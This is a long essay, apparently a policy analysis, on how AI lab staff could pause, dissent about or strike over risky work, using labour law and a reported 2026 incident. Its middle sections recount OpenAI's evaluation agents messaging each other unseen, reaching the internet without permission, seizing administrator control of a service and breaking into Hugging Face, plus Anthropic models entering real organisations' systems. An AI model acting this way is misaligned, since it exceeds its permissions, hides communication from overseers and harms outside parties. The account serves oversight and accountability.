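Under section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act, an elected safety representative can halt work if she considers that employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it. The work stays halted until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether it may continue. She may stop only as much work as she considers necessary and must tell the employer immediately. The Act also protects her from liability for the employer's losses, which could exceed her yearly pay after an hour's stoppage.

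Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state except Victoria has adopted, contains a similar power in section 85. An elected representative can direct colleagues in her work group to stop work if she reasonably believes they face a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. She must have completed approved training, and she must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent.

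A recent case tested the Australian rule. In February 2020 Theo Seremetidis, a representative at Qantas's ground-handling subsidiary in Sydney, advised colleagues to stop cleaning planes from China because of the new coronavirus, and the company stood him down. The state safety regulator prosecuted the company, and in 2024, four years after the incident, a court fined it A$250,000 and awarded Seremetidis about A$21,000.

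Neither power would have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack put no employee in physical danger. A developer could still write a similar power into an agreement. For example, a representative could stop one test run, but not the whole laboratory, until a neutral person ruled on the stoppage. The ruling would be due within 24 hours, and the company would promise not to punish the representative if the alarm proved false.

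### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, lets its employees challenge its decisions through a procedure for differing professional opinions. An employee files a written opinion against an established position. A senior manager then appoints a panel of people who weren't involved, including one from a list that the employee proposes. The panel reports to the manager, who makes the decision. The employee can appeal to the agency's senior leadership, and can also ask the NRC to publish the file.

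Employees can also object before a decision is made. Someone who worked on a document can decline to endorse it and write down why. Her managers have to reply in writing, and the official who signs the document sees both the objection and the reply.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the reactors could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Peck got a reasoned answer from people outside his chain of command, and the public could eventually read both sides' arguments.

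Staff don't always trust the procedure. In 2016, seven NRC engineers filed a public petition instead of using it to press for repairs to an electrical weakness affecting nearly all American nuclear plants. Two years later, an internal agency study recorded complaints from employees who believed that filing a dissent had damaged their careers.

The procedure would suit an AI developer's investigation or a disputed restart, but not a live emergency, since an NRC case can take months. A developer could keep the panel and the employee's right to propose a member, but shorten the deadline for restarts to three days.

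### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On Saturday 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar messages in a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can hack. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

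On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen such messages in May, and responders had seen them again in June.

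Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI received another alert at 12:03 UTC, shortly after five in the morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs five and a half hours later. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them during its own investigation. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

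Many OpenAI employees then worked on the response, and teams from across the company reported regularly to executives. Outside lawyers advised the company, and the security company CrowdStrike worked for those lawyers. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation and the repairs.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher carried out a separate study of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They read about 1,300 transcripts or had AI systems analyse them, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

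Their investigation was limited to seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, nearly all about the agents' actions and reasoning. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that they had noted every important removal. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and editing choices. On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access the NTSB gets.

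No staff body appears to have had a formal role in the incident response. The reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood don't mention a union, an elected representative or a staff committee. Employees took part as responders, researchers or managers, and none was assigned to represent their colleagues.

As a result, OpenAI alone examined why the sightings in May and June hadn't led to an earlier stop. It wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that it was still reviewing its procedures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

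### How OpenAI paused and restarted training

OpenAI first stopped runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 23 July it had shut down most work with the family of models behind the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a wider pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The largest planned run stayed on hold, while staff checked other work case by case before it could resume.

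OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still waiting. Neither post names the person or committee that approved the restart. In its technical report, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides on pausing work, notifying affected companies and resuming, so these responsibilities had apparently been unclear.

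After a serious alert, OpenAI's monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, before this change, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Staff must now justify continuing rather than stopping, which is probably the most useful change for an employee who has doubts outside working hours. But management wrote the rule and can change it, and the posts don't describe any protection for an engineer who pauses an expensive run by mistake.

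These measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing for the investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### Anthropic's incidents that summer

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On Thursday 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By Friday it had found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. On Monday it notified Irregular, the partner whose test environments were involved, and tried to contact the three organisations but reached only two. It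 published its account on Thursday 30 July.

Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify people after finding the incidents, while OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But Anthropic found its incidents through its own search, before any victim had complained. Neither company noticed quickly. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and OpenAI's alarm on 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

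Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review.

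Anthropic had also paused earlier, in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Outsiders heard about this pause only afterwards. Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in training. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitor's warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. A staff representative could help here without a veto, for example by asking a second person to recheck 50 dismissed warnings each month.

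Anthropic doesn't mention a staff body in its accounts either. The company planned an independent review by METR. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

### A hypothetical joint review group at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI had set up a joint review group at the start of May 2026, with two managers, two elected employees and an outside engineer whom the other four had chosen. The group is hypothetical, and it has the benefit of hindsight. It works under four rules:

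- Responders can stop any model or test without asking the group.
- The group hears within an hour about any alert suggesting that a model has exceeded its permissions, and within a day about any similar observation by a team. It keeps a register of both.
- Any two members can pause one evaluation for 24 hours.
- After a serious incident, a restart needs three of the five votes within 24 hours. If the group votes no or misses the deadline, a named board member decides within another 24 hours. Any member can attach a dissent.

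| Date | What OpenAI did | What the group could do | Group's time | Delay to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw messages and internet access | Register the sighting and ask other teams about it | 2 hours | None |
| 27 June | On-call staff let the run continue | Compare the alert with the May entry, and perhaps pause the run | 3 hours | Up to 24 hours for one evaluation |
| 5–7 July | Responders repaired the service, and evaluations resumed | Ask whether the repair stops the messages and who will watch the new runs | 1 day | 1 to 2 days |
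| 19 July | Responders began stopping the runs | Receive notice and confirm that copies of the logs exist | 4 hours | None |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public | Read the public statement and ask for the earlier sightings to be included | 2 hours | Up to 2 hours for the statement, none for Hugging Face |
| 29 July–26 August | METR and Redwood studied the agents | Interview staff about the decisions in May, June and early July | 10 working days | None, if done in parallel |
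| 28 August | The largest run restarted | Check the evidence that the new requirements are in place | 1 day | None if the papers arrive by 26 August, otherwise up to 2 days |

The group would probably have helped most between 5 and 7 July. Its register would have shown the leaders that agents had been messaging each other since May, so the problem was larger than one overloaded service. They could then have asked whether the agents would find another way to communicate, as they did on 8 July.

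But a two-day delay might only have postponed the attack by two days. The agents later used a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about, and the group was very unlikely to find it. The group could have required live monitoring before the evaluations restarted. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Extending that system took weeks, however, so the requirement might have kept the evaluations paused for much of July. Both managers might well have voted to resume, which would have given the outsider the deciding vote.

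The group might not have changed anything on 27 June, since an elected researcher who knew these evaluations might have agreed with the on-call staff that the run could continue. The register would at least have preserved the reasons for that decision.

In August, the group's interviews would have covered what METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out. The group could also have interviewed the two employees who had warned executives about weak monitoring before the attack.

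### Speed, secrecy, lawyers and blame

Under the hypothetical rules, a shutdown never needs the joint group's approval. If it did, managers would be right to worry about speed. The group can delay restarts and one public statement, and two of its members can pause a single evaluation for a day. The group also needs people on call. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, and a group that met only during office hours would have missed the first day each time. With only two elected members, each would be on call every other week, so they would need deputies.

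False alarms could take up more time than real incidents. If five alerts a week each took two people three hours, the group would spend 30 hours a week on them. It should therefore receive a short notice of most alerts and meet only about the serious ones. A restart also should not have to wait for a complete explanation. METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

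Security is a good reason to limit what representatives can copy or take home, especially while attackers could still use an unrepaired flaw, but it is a weaker reason to exclude them. OpenAI let three outsiders study more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises, so it could presumably let two vetted employees do the same. Contact with outside experts needs clearer rules, because OpenAI later dismissed staff who had worked with METR. Before an incident, the group's members should have written permission stating whom they can talk to, about what and through which channels.

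Legal privilege is a harder problem. In the United States, a company can usually keep communications with its lawyers out of court, but sharing them widely can weaken or end that protection. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach. Lawyers had commissioned the report, but the bank had shared it with about 50 employees and several regulators, and the court thought the consultant would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The retailer Target fared better in 2015 because it had run two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for ordinary business purposes. A court let it withhold most documents from the lawyers' investigation.

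A developer could do the same and put the joint group on the business side, where it would see logs, dates and decisions but not legal advice. People suing the company might obtain the group's report, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows that this risk is real. Managers will therefore be tempted to give the group very little information. But privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a court could probably still find out who saw the May messages and when.

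The group would also have to ask why colleagues let the 27 June run continue, and some of those colleagues may have voted for the representative who asks. Aviation eases this problem by limiting punishment for honest mistakes. A developer could similarly leave names out of the group's report and send suspected deliberate violations to a separate disciplinary process. A representative who had reviewed someone's decision shouldn't defend that person in a disciplinary hearing. Keeping the group out of discipline would also reduce the risk that it would count as a management-controlled union under American labour law.

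Anthropic cites a "blameless postmortem culture" in its account of the July incidents. Such a culture makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but it can also protect executives who ignored a warning. A report that leaves out the on-call engineer's name should still record how many people were watching the runs, who set that number and whether anyone had objected.

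## Refusing work, striking and agreements across companies

A review group can record an engineer's dissent, but executives can still restart the run. When talks and dissents have failed, staff can withhold their work. The main ways of doing so differ in how much they cost the company, how much the employee risks, and whether staff can use them more than once.

| Action | Cost to the employer | Risk to the employee | Can staff repeat it? |
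|---|---|---|---|
| Individual refusal | Small, unless she is hard to replace | Discipline or dismissal | Yes, while she keeps her job |
| Research strike | Slower progress on the main models | Lawful dismissal in the US, loss of all pay in the UK | In the UK, yes, after a valid ballot |
| Full strike | Most research stops, but existing products keep running for a while | Lost pay, and permanent replacement in the US | Yes, but a series of short strikes loses protection in the US |
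| Joint resignation | Whole teams leave | Her job, unvested shares and perhaps her visa | Rarely |

### Individual refusal

An engineer who refuses to adapt a model for a military customer has little effect on the company if a colleague takes over. American employers can usually dismiss her, because she is acting only for herself. However, federal law requires employers to accommodate religious objections unless doing so would be a substantial burden, and the agency that enforces it also counts moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A pacifist might therefore get a transfer, but a political objection to one contract probably wouldn't qualify.

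Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind, protested on her own in April 2026. She began using sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She resigned in October and later said that staff "should have gone on strike this year". Her absence is very unlikely to have delayed the Pentagon's work, since she had no part in it. Taking sick leave as a protest also gives an employer a reason for discipline unrelated to the cause.

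Refusal has more effect when the company needs a particular person's signature. If an engineer who ran a failed weapons test won't sign a misleading report about it, her manager has to find someone else who will, and the file will show that a different person signed.

### Research strikes

The DeepMind staff who considered a research strike planned to stop improving Gemini but keep making minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice, according to a Guardian report that Lovely quotes.

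Managers would find it hard to detect a strike in which researchers withhold good ideas, because the strikers would look much like researchers who hadn't had any. But an unnoticed strike puts no pressure on the leadership, which has to know why progress has slowed before it can offer something in return. The strikers would therefore have to identify themselves eventually.

In the United States, employees who refuse part of their work could lose their jobs, because the National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect partial strikes. Landry (2016) explains in *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices* that such strikes lose protection because of their form, whatever the strikers want. A research strike for higher pay would be just as unprotected as one against a military contract. Employees can't even slow down to match a pay cut, according to Truthout's *A Strike Is a Strike and Only a Strike*.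 American law thus gives more protection to a complete walkout, which hurts the company more. The usual justification is that full strikers give up their wages, while partial strikers collect full pay and choose which instructions to follow.

British law treats a research strike as action short of a strike. A union can call one after a proper ballot. The company then can't lawfully dismiss members for taking part, but it can refuse to pay them. In a 1989 case, a London council officer did all his work except answering councillors' enquiries. The council had warned that it wouldn't accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal let it withhold his whole salary for about five weeks, although he later cleared the backlog in a few hours.

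The union must also give the employer notice, so a secret research strike would almost certainly be unofficial. Employees dismissed during unofficial action normally can't claim unfair dismissal.

### Full strikes in the United States

American employers can't dismiss people for a lawful strike over pay or working conditions, but they can hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers who offer to return have to wait for a suitable vacancy, according to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*. The Supreme Court accepted the use of permanent replacements in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938).

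A company can't permanently replace staff who strike over an unfair labour practice, meaning a breach of the Act by their employer. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had walked out over the dismissal of their three colleagues in October. They would have been safe from permanent replacement only if the NLRB later found that the dismissals broke the Act, and they couldn't have known that when they walked out.

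A strike over company policy carries more risk. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that staff who strike over safety issues unrelated to their work lose only their protection against dismissal. This is often right, but the NLRB lists some strikes as unlawful, including a union's strike to make its employer stop doing business with someone else. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied this rule to dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their motive was political. A union that struck to make Google drop the Pentagon as a customer might therefore have to pay damages. A court could distinguish the two cases, because Google chose its contract while the shipping companies had no part in the dispute. Even so, the union would be safer demanding that Google not assign union members to the contract.

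Staff also risk discipline if they take part in a planned series of short strikes. CalChamber's *Legality of Intermittent or Partial Strike* summarises a 2019 NLRB ruling that Walmart could discipline workers for absences during one of several such walkouts. Two strikes over separate breakdowns in talks are less likely to count as a series.

Laboratory staff are willing to strike, as researchers at Harvard University have done. Graduate students there walked out in late October 2026 for the second time in six months, and a union of academic workers joined them in November. About 6,500 people were then on strike and laboratories were empty, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Academic Workers Begin Strike*. The academic workers' union was still negotiating its first contract more than two years after it formed, so the strike is better evidence that staff will strike than that they will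 win.

How quickly a strike would hurt an AI developer is uncertain. Liguori told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers can't withstand strikes. But one of the organisers Smith interviewed in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* recalls that Elon Musk dismissed about 80 percent of Twitter's staff after buying the company, and the site kept running. A strike would probably hurt a developer more by delaying its next model while rivals continued with theirs.

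A strike for safety could also cause an accident. If the people monitoring a hacking test walk out halfway through, nobody may notice if the agents escape. The NLRB says strikers can lose protection if they don't take reasonable precautions against imminent damage to their employer's property. Organisers should ask the company to stop risky runs before the strike begins, and leave enough people at work to monitor any it won't stop.

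### Abnormally dangerous work

Section 502 of the US law on labour relations seems at first to suit AI staff. Under it, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment aren't on strike (U.S. Code, *Saving provisions*, 2022), so they can walk out even if their union has promised not to strike. In one early case, metal polishers left when a blower failed to clear the dust from their workroom, and the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the company should have let them return after the repair (*Status of a Walkout Prompted by Health Reasons*).

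The leading modern case began in May 1981 at TNS, a Tennessee factory that made armour-piercing projectiles from depleted uranium. Workers walked out over radioactive dust, and the company permanently replaced them. In 1999 the NLRB ordered it to take them back, and set out what workers in such a case must prove:

- They honestly believed the conditions were abnormally dangerous.
- This belief contributed to the walkout.
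- Objective evidence supported it.
- The danger was an immediate threat to employees' health or safety.

In *TNS, Inc. v. N.L.R.B.* (2002), the Sixth Circuit accepted the NLRB's reading of the law, including the ban on permanent replacement. But it cancelled the award because the objective evidence was too weak and the case had taken 17 years. The court had deferred to the NLRB's interpretation under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so another court might now read the section more narrowly.

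An engineer who fears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is worried about the public, so the section almost certainly doesn't protect her. If she fears that the model could kill everyone, including her, she would still need objective evidence of an immediate danger at her workplace. A technician who handles dangerous pathogens for a developer's biology tests would have a much better claim.

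### A British strike over military contracts

A British union that calls a strike encourages its members to break their contracts, which would normally allow the employer to sue it. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union from such claims if it acts in a trade dispute and follows the rules on ballots and notice. The union doesn't need the employer to recognise it first, so the Communication Workers Union could hold a strike ballot of its members at DeepMind now.

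Section 244 defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to matters on a fixed list. The list includes terms and conditions, the duties of employment, the allocation of work, discipline and union recognition, but not the employer's choice of customers.

The closest precedent is from 1977, when a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term saying that staff needn't take part in such broadcasts. In a later case, a House of Lords judge warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term.

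The House of Lords took a more generous view in a 2003 case about teachers who had refused to teach a disruptive pupil after their school was ordered to take him back. It held that the dispute over whether they had to teach him concerned their terms and conditions of employment.

A demand that Google end its Pentagon contract would therefore probably fail the test. A demand that no engineer have to adapt Gemini for a military customer has a reasonable chance of passing, especially if managers are already assigning such work. Google's lawyers would argue that the dispute is still mainly about the contract, and they could quote the campaign's public demands. If Google keeps refusing recognition, a strike over that refusal would be more likely to pass, because recognition is on the list.

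The union must give Google a week's notice of the ballot and then hold a secret vote among the members it expects to call out. The voting paper has separate questions on a strike and on action short of a strike, so a union planning a research strike needs a majority on the second. If members vote in favour, the union must give ten days' notice before any action starts. A successful ballot is now valid for 12 months, so one vote could cover a year of stopping work on Gemini for one week each month. The Employment Rights Act 2025 also provides for ending the 50% turnout requirement, but organisers would need to check whether that change is in force before setting a turnout target.

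### Joint resignation

Staff can legally resign over anything, including a military contract or a model's design. But an employee who leaves gives up any shares that have not yet vested. An engineer with $2 million in shares due to vest over the next two years would lose all of it, and most people would not give up that much to protest against a single failed test.

Visas add to the risk for foreign staff, for whom striking is often safer than resigning. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, doesn't lose her status just by joining a strike. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. British rules generally don't let sponsored workers go unpaid for more than four weeks, but they make an exception for lawful industrial action.

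When staff resign, the employer may suddenly lose years of experience, but those who leave have nothing left to threaten it with. If they join a rival, they may speed up the same work there. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 had jobs waiting at Microsoft and never had to carry out the threat.

A conditional pledge would let staff use the threat of resignation more carefully. Each person would sign a promise to resign if the company did something specific, such as releasing a model that had failed a named test. A lawyer could keep the names secret and tell the company only how many people had signed. The condition is difficult to write. Executives won't believe that 200 people would give up millions over a minor breach, but if the condition is a disaster, the resignations will come too late. Management could also evade a condition tied to a named test by renaming the test.

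Share sales affect how believable the pledge is. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Employees usually have to wait some months after such a sale to sell their own shares. Until then they have a strong reason not to cause trouble, but once they have sold, they can afford to leave.

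### Why the companies fear antitrust law

Any of these actions may help a rival, but the companies fear that agreeing to slow down together would break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from unreasonably restricting competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to limit output or slow innovation.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a narrow government waiver covering certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad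 exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Talking about safety and agreeing to slow down are legally quite different. Officials have long accepted that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this doesn't settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Private parties can also sue. A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

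A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the experts in that report opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance.

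### The labour exemption and its limits

Alexander proposes that staff make the agreements their employers can't. American workers have an antitrust exemption under the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. Without it, an agreement to demand the same wage could count as price-fixing. The exemption protects unions that pursue their members' interests without combining with businesses. The courts have also exempted some agreements between unions and employers. The FTC explained its reading of the labour exemption in January 2025, but Mondaq points out that an agency can't create a new one.

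Three Supreme Court cases show where the protection ends.

*Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945) concerned agreements between New York's electricians' union and local contractors and manufacturers. The contractors bought only from the manufacturers in the scheme, who sold only to contractors employing the union's members. Outside firms couldn't sell in the city, and prices rose. The Supreme Court held that the union could lawfully have pursued many of the same aims alone, but that it lost its antitrust exemption by joining businesses in a plan to control the market.

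*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) concerned an alleged deal between the miners' union and large coal companies to impose high wages on small mines that couldn't afford them. The Court held that a union may decide for itself to seek the same wage everywhere, but that it loses its antitrust exemption if it promises one group of employers that it will impose that wage on others.

In *Connell Construction v. Plumbers Local 100* (1975), a union picketed a building contractor until it agreed to hire only subcontractors that had a contract with the union. The union didn't represent the contractor's employees or want to. The Supreme Court held that the agreement wasn't exempt from antitrust law, because it shut other subcontractors out of the market and didn't arise from bargaining over working conditions at the contractor.

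### Alexander's example of two staff bodies

In the example on Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's leadership orders researchers to switch to a looped transformer, a design that could let a model do more of its reasoning where people can't read it. When the staff object, Sam Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. The OpenAI staff then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike against the same design. They say yes, so neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead by building one.

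The two groups have the best case for an exemption if they reach this agreement entirely on their own. But the agreement is mainly about product design, and a court might decide that the exemption doesn't cover that, just as the NLRB might decide that the strike isn't about working conditions. The staff would have a stronger case if they demanded that no employee have to build or approve a model she can't monitor properly, because that demand concerns their own duties.

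The risk increases if Altman encourages the call. The staff would then look like messengers for two companies that want to slow down together, much like the union in *Allen Bradley*. Alexander acknowledges in a footnote that the example may be borderline legal, partly because it could look like a private understanding between Altman and Amodei.

Altman might also offer to give up the design if the staff make sure that Anthropic does the same. That bargain is risky under *Pennington*, because a union would be promising one employer to impose terms on another. Yet an executive worried about rivals would want this promise most. The two companies' staff can reduce the risk by keeping any condition between themselves. Each group would say it will refuse the work if the other does, and neither company would promise anything about its competitor.

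The two groups would also have to describe the design without revealing secrets, a serious concern after OpenAI's October dismissals. They could do this by basing their pledge on published research. Checking that the pledge is kept is harder, since Anthropic's staff can't see what OpenAI is training. An outside evaluator with access to both companies might be able to confirm that neither had broken the pledge, but only if both allowed it to.

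Alexander notes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model, but he hopes the agreement would become an industry standard or a starting point for government. If the two groups tried to make their employers boycott suppliers that hadn't signed, *Connell* would apply. DeepMind's London staff could join the pledge, but British law doesn't protect a strike in support of workers at another company. To strike with legal protection, they would need a trade dispute with Google over their own work.

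Alexander is not very worried about breaking the rules because he expects penalties to be weak and court cases to outlast the race to build advanced AI. But antitrust plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and a researcher with a visa and a mortgage may not want to rely on his predictions.

### Scarce researchers and automated research

Alexander puts the value of good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each. Supporters of the DeepMind union told Steinhorn that the company is so worried about losing people that it hasn't had layoffs in years. High pay reflects how much a company needs a researcher, but it also gives her more to lose.

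Developers are trying to rely less on these researchers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised that work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company said Claude had written over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

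There are good reasons to doubt how much these figures mean. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and it published the 26 percent figure two months before it sold shares to the public. A share of code measures only quantity, and a person may still have made the one decision that mattered. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

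None of these figures measures how long the company could manage without the strikers, which matters most in a strike. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and 20 of them choose the problems for its AI agents and check the results. If those 20 walk out, the company loses their work and much of the agents' work too, so automation has given them more power. The other 80 have probably lost power, because agents can do more of their work. The 20 lose their advantage once any of the 80 can supervise the agents equally well.

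Lovely's claim that staff power is near its peak is therefore plausible for most researchers, but a small group might still gain power for a while. Nobody can date the peak with much confidence, and even Lovely expected full automation of AI research to take longer than the shortest forecasts from early 2026. No frontier developer appears to have faced a strike by its researchers, so estimates of their present power are also partly guesses.

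If staff's bargaining power is close to its peak, they have little time for legal cases that take years, but striking before they have enough support would also waste that power. They could use it to ask for measures that will still work when the company needs them less. A contractual right to refuse a project helps only people who still work there, while an outside auditor with access to test results could continue checking the company's models after most of the researchers had gone.
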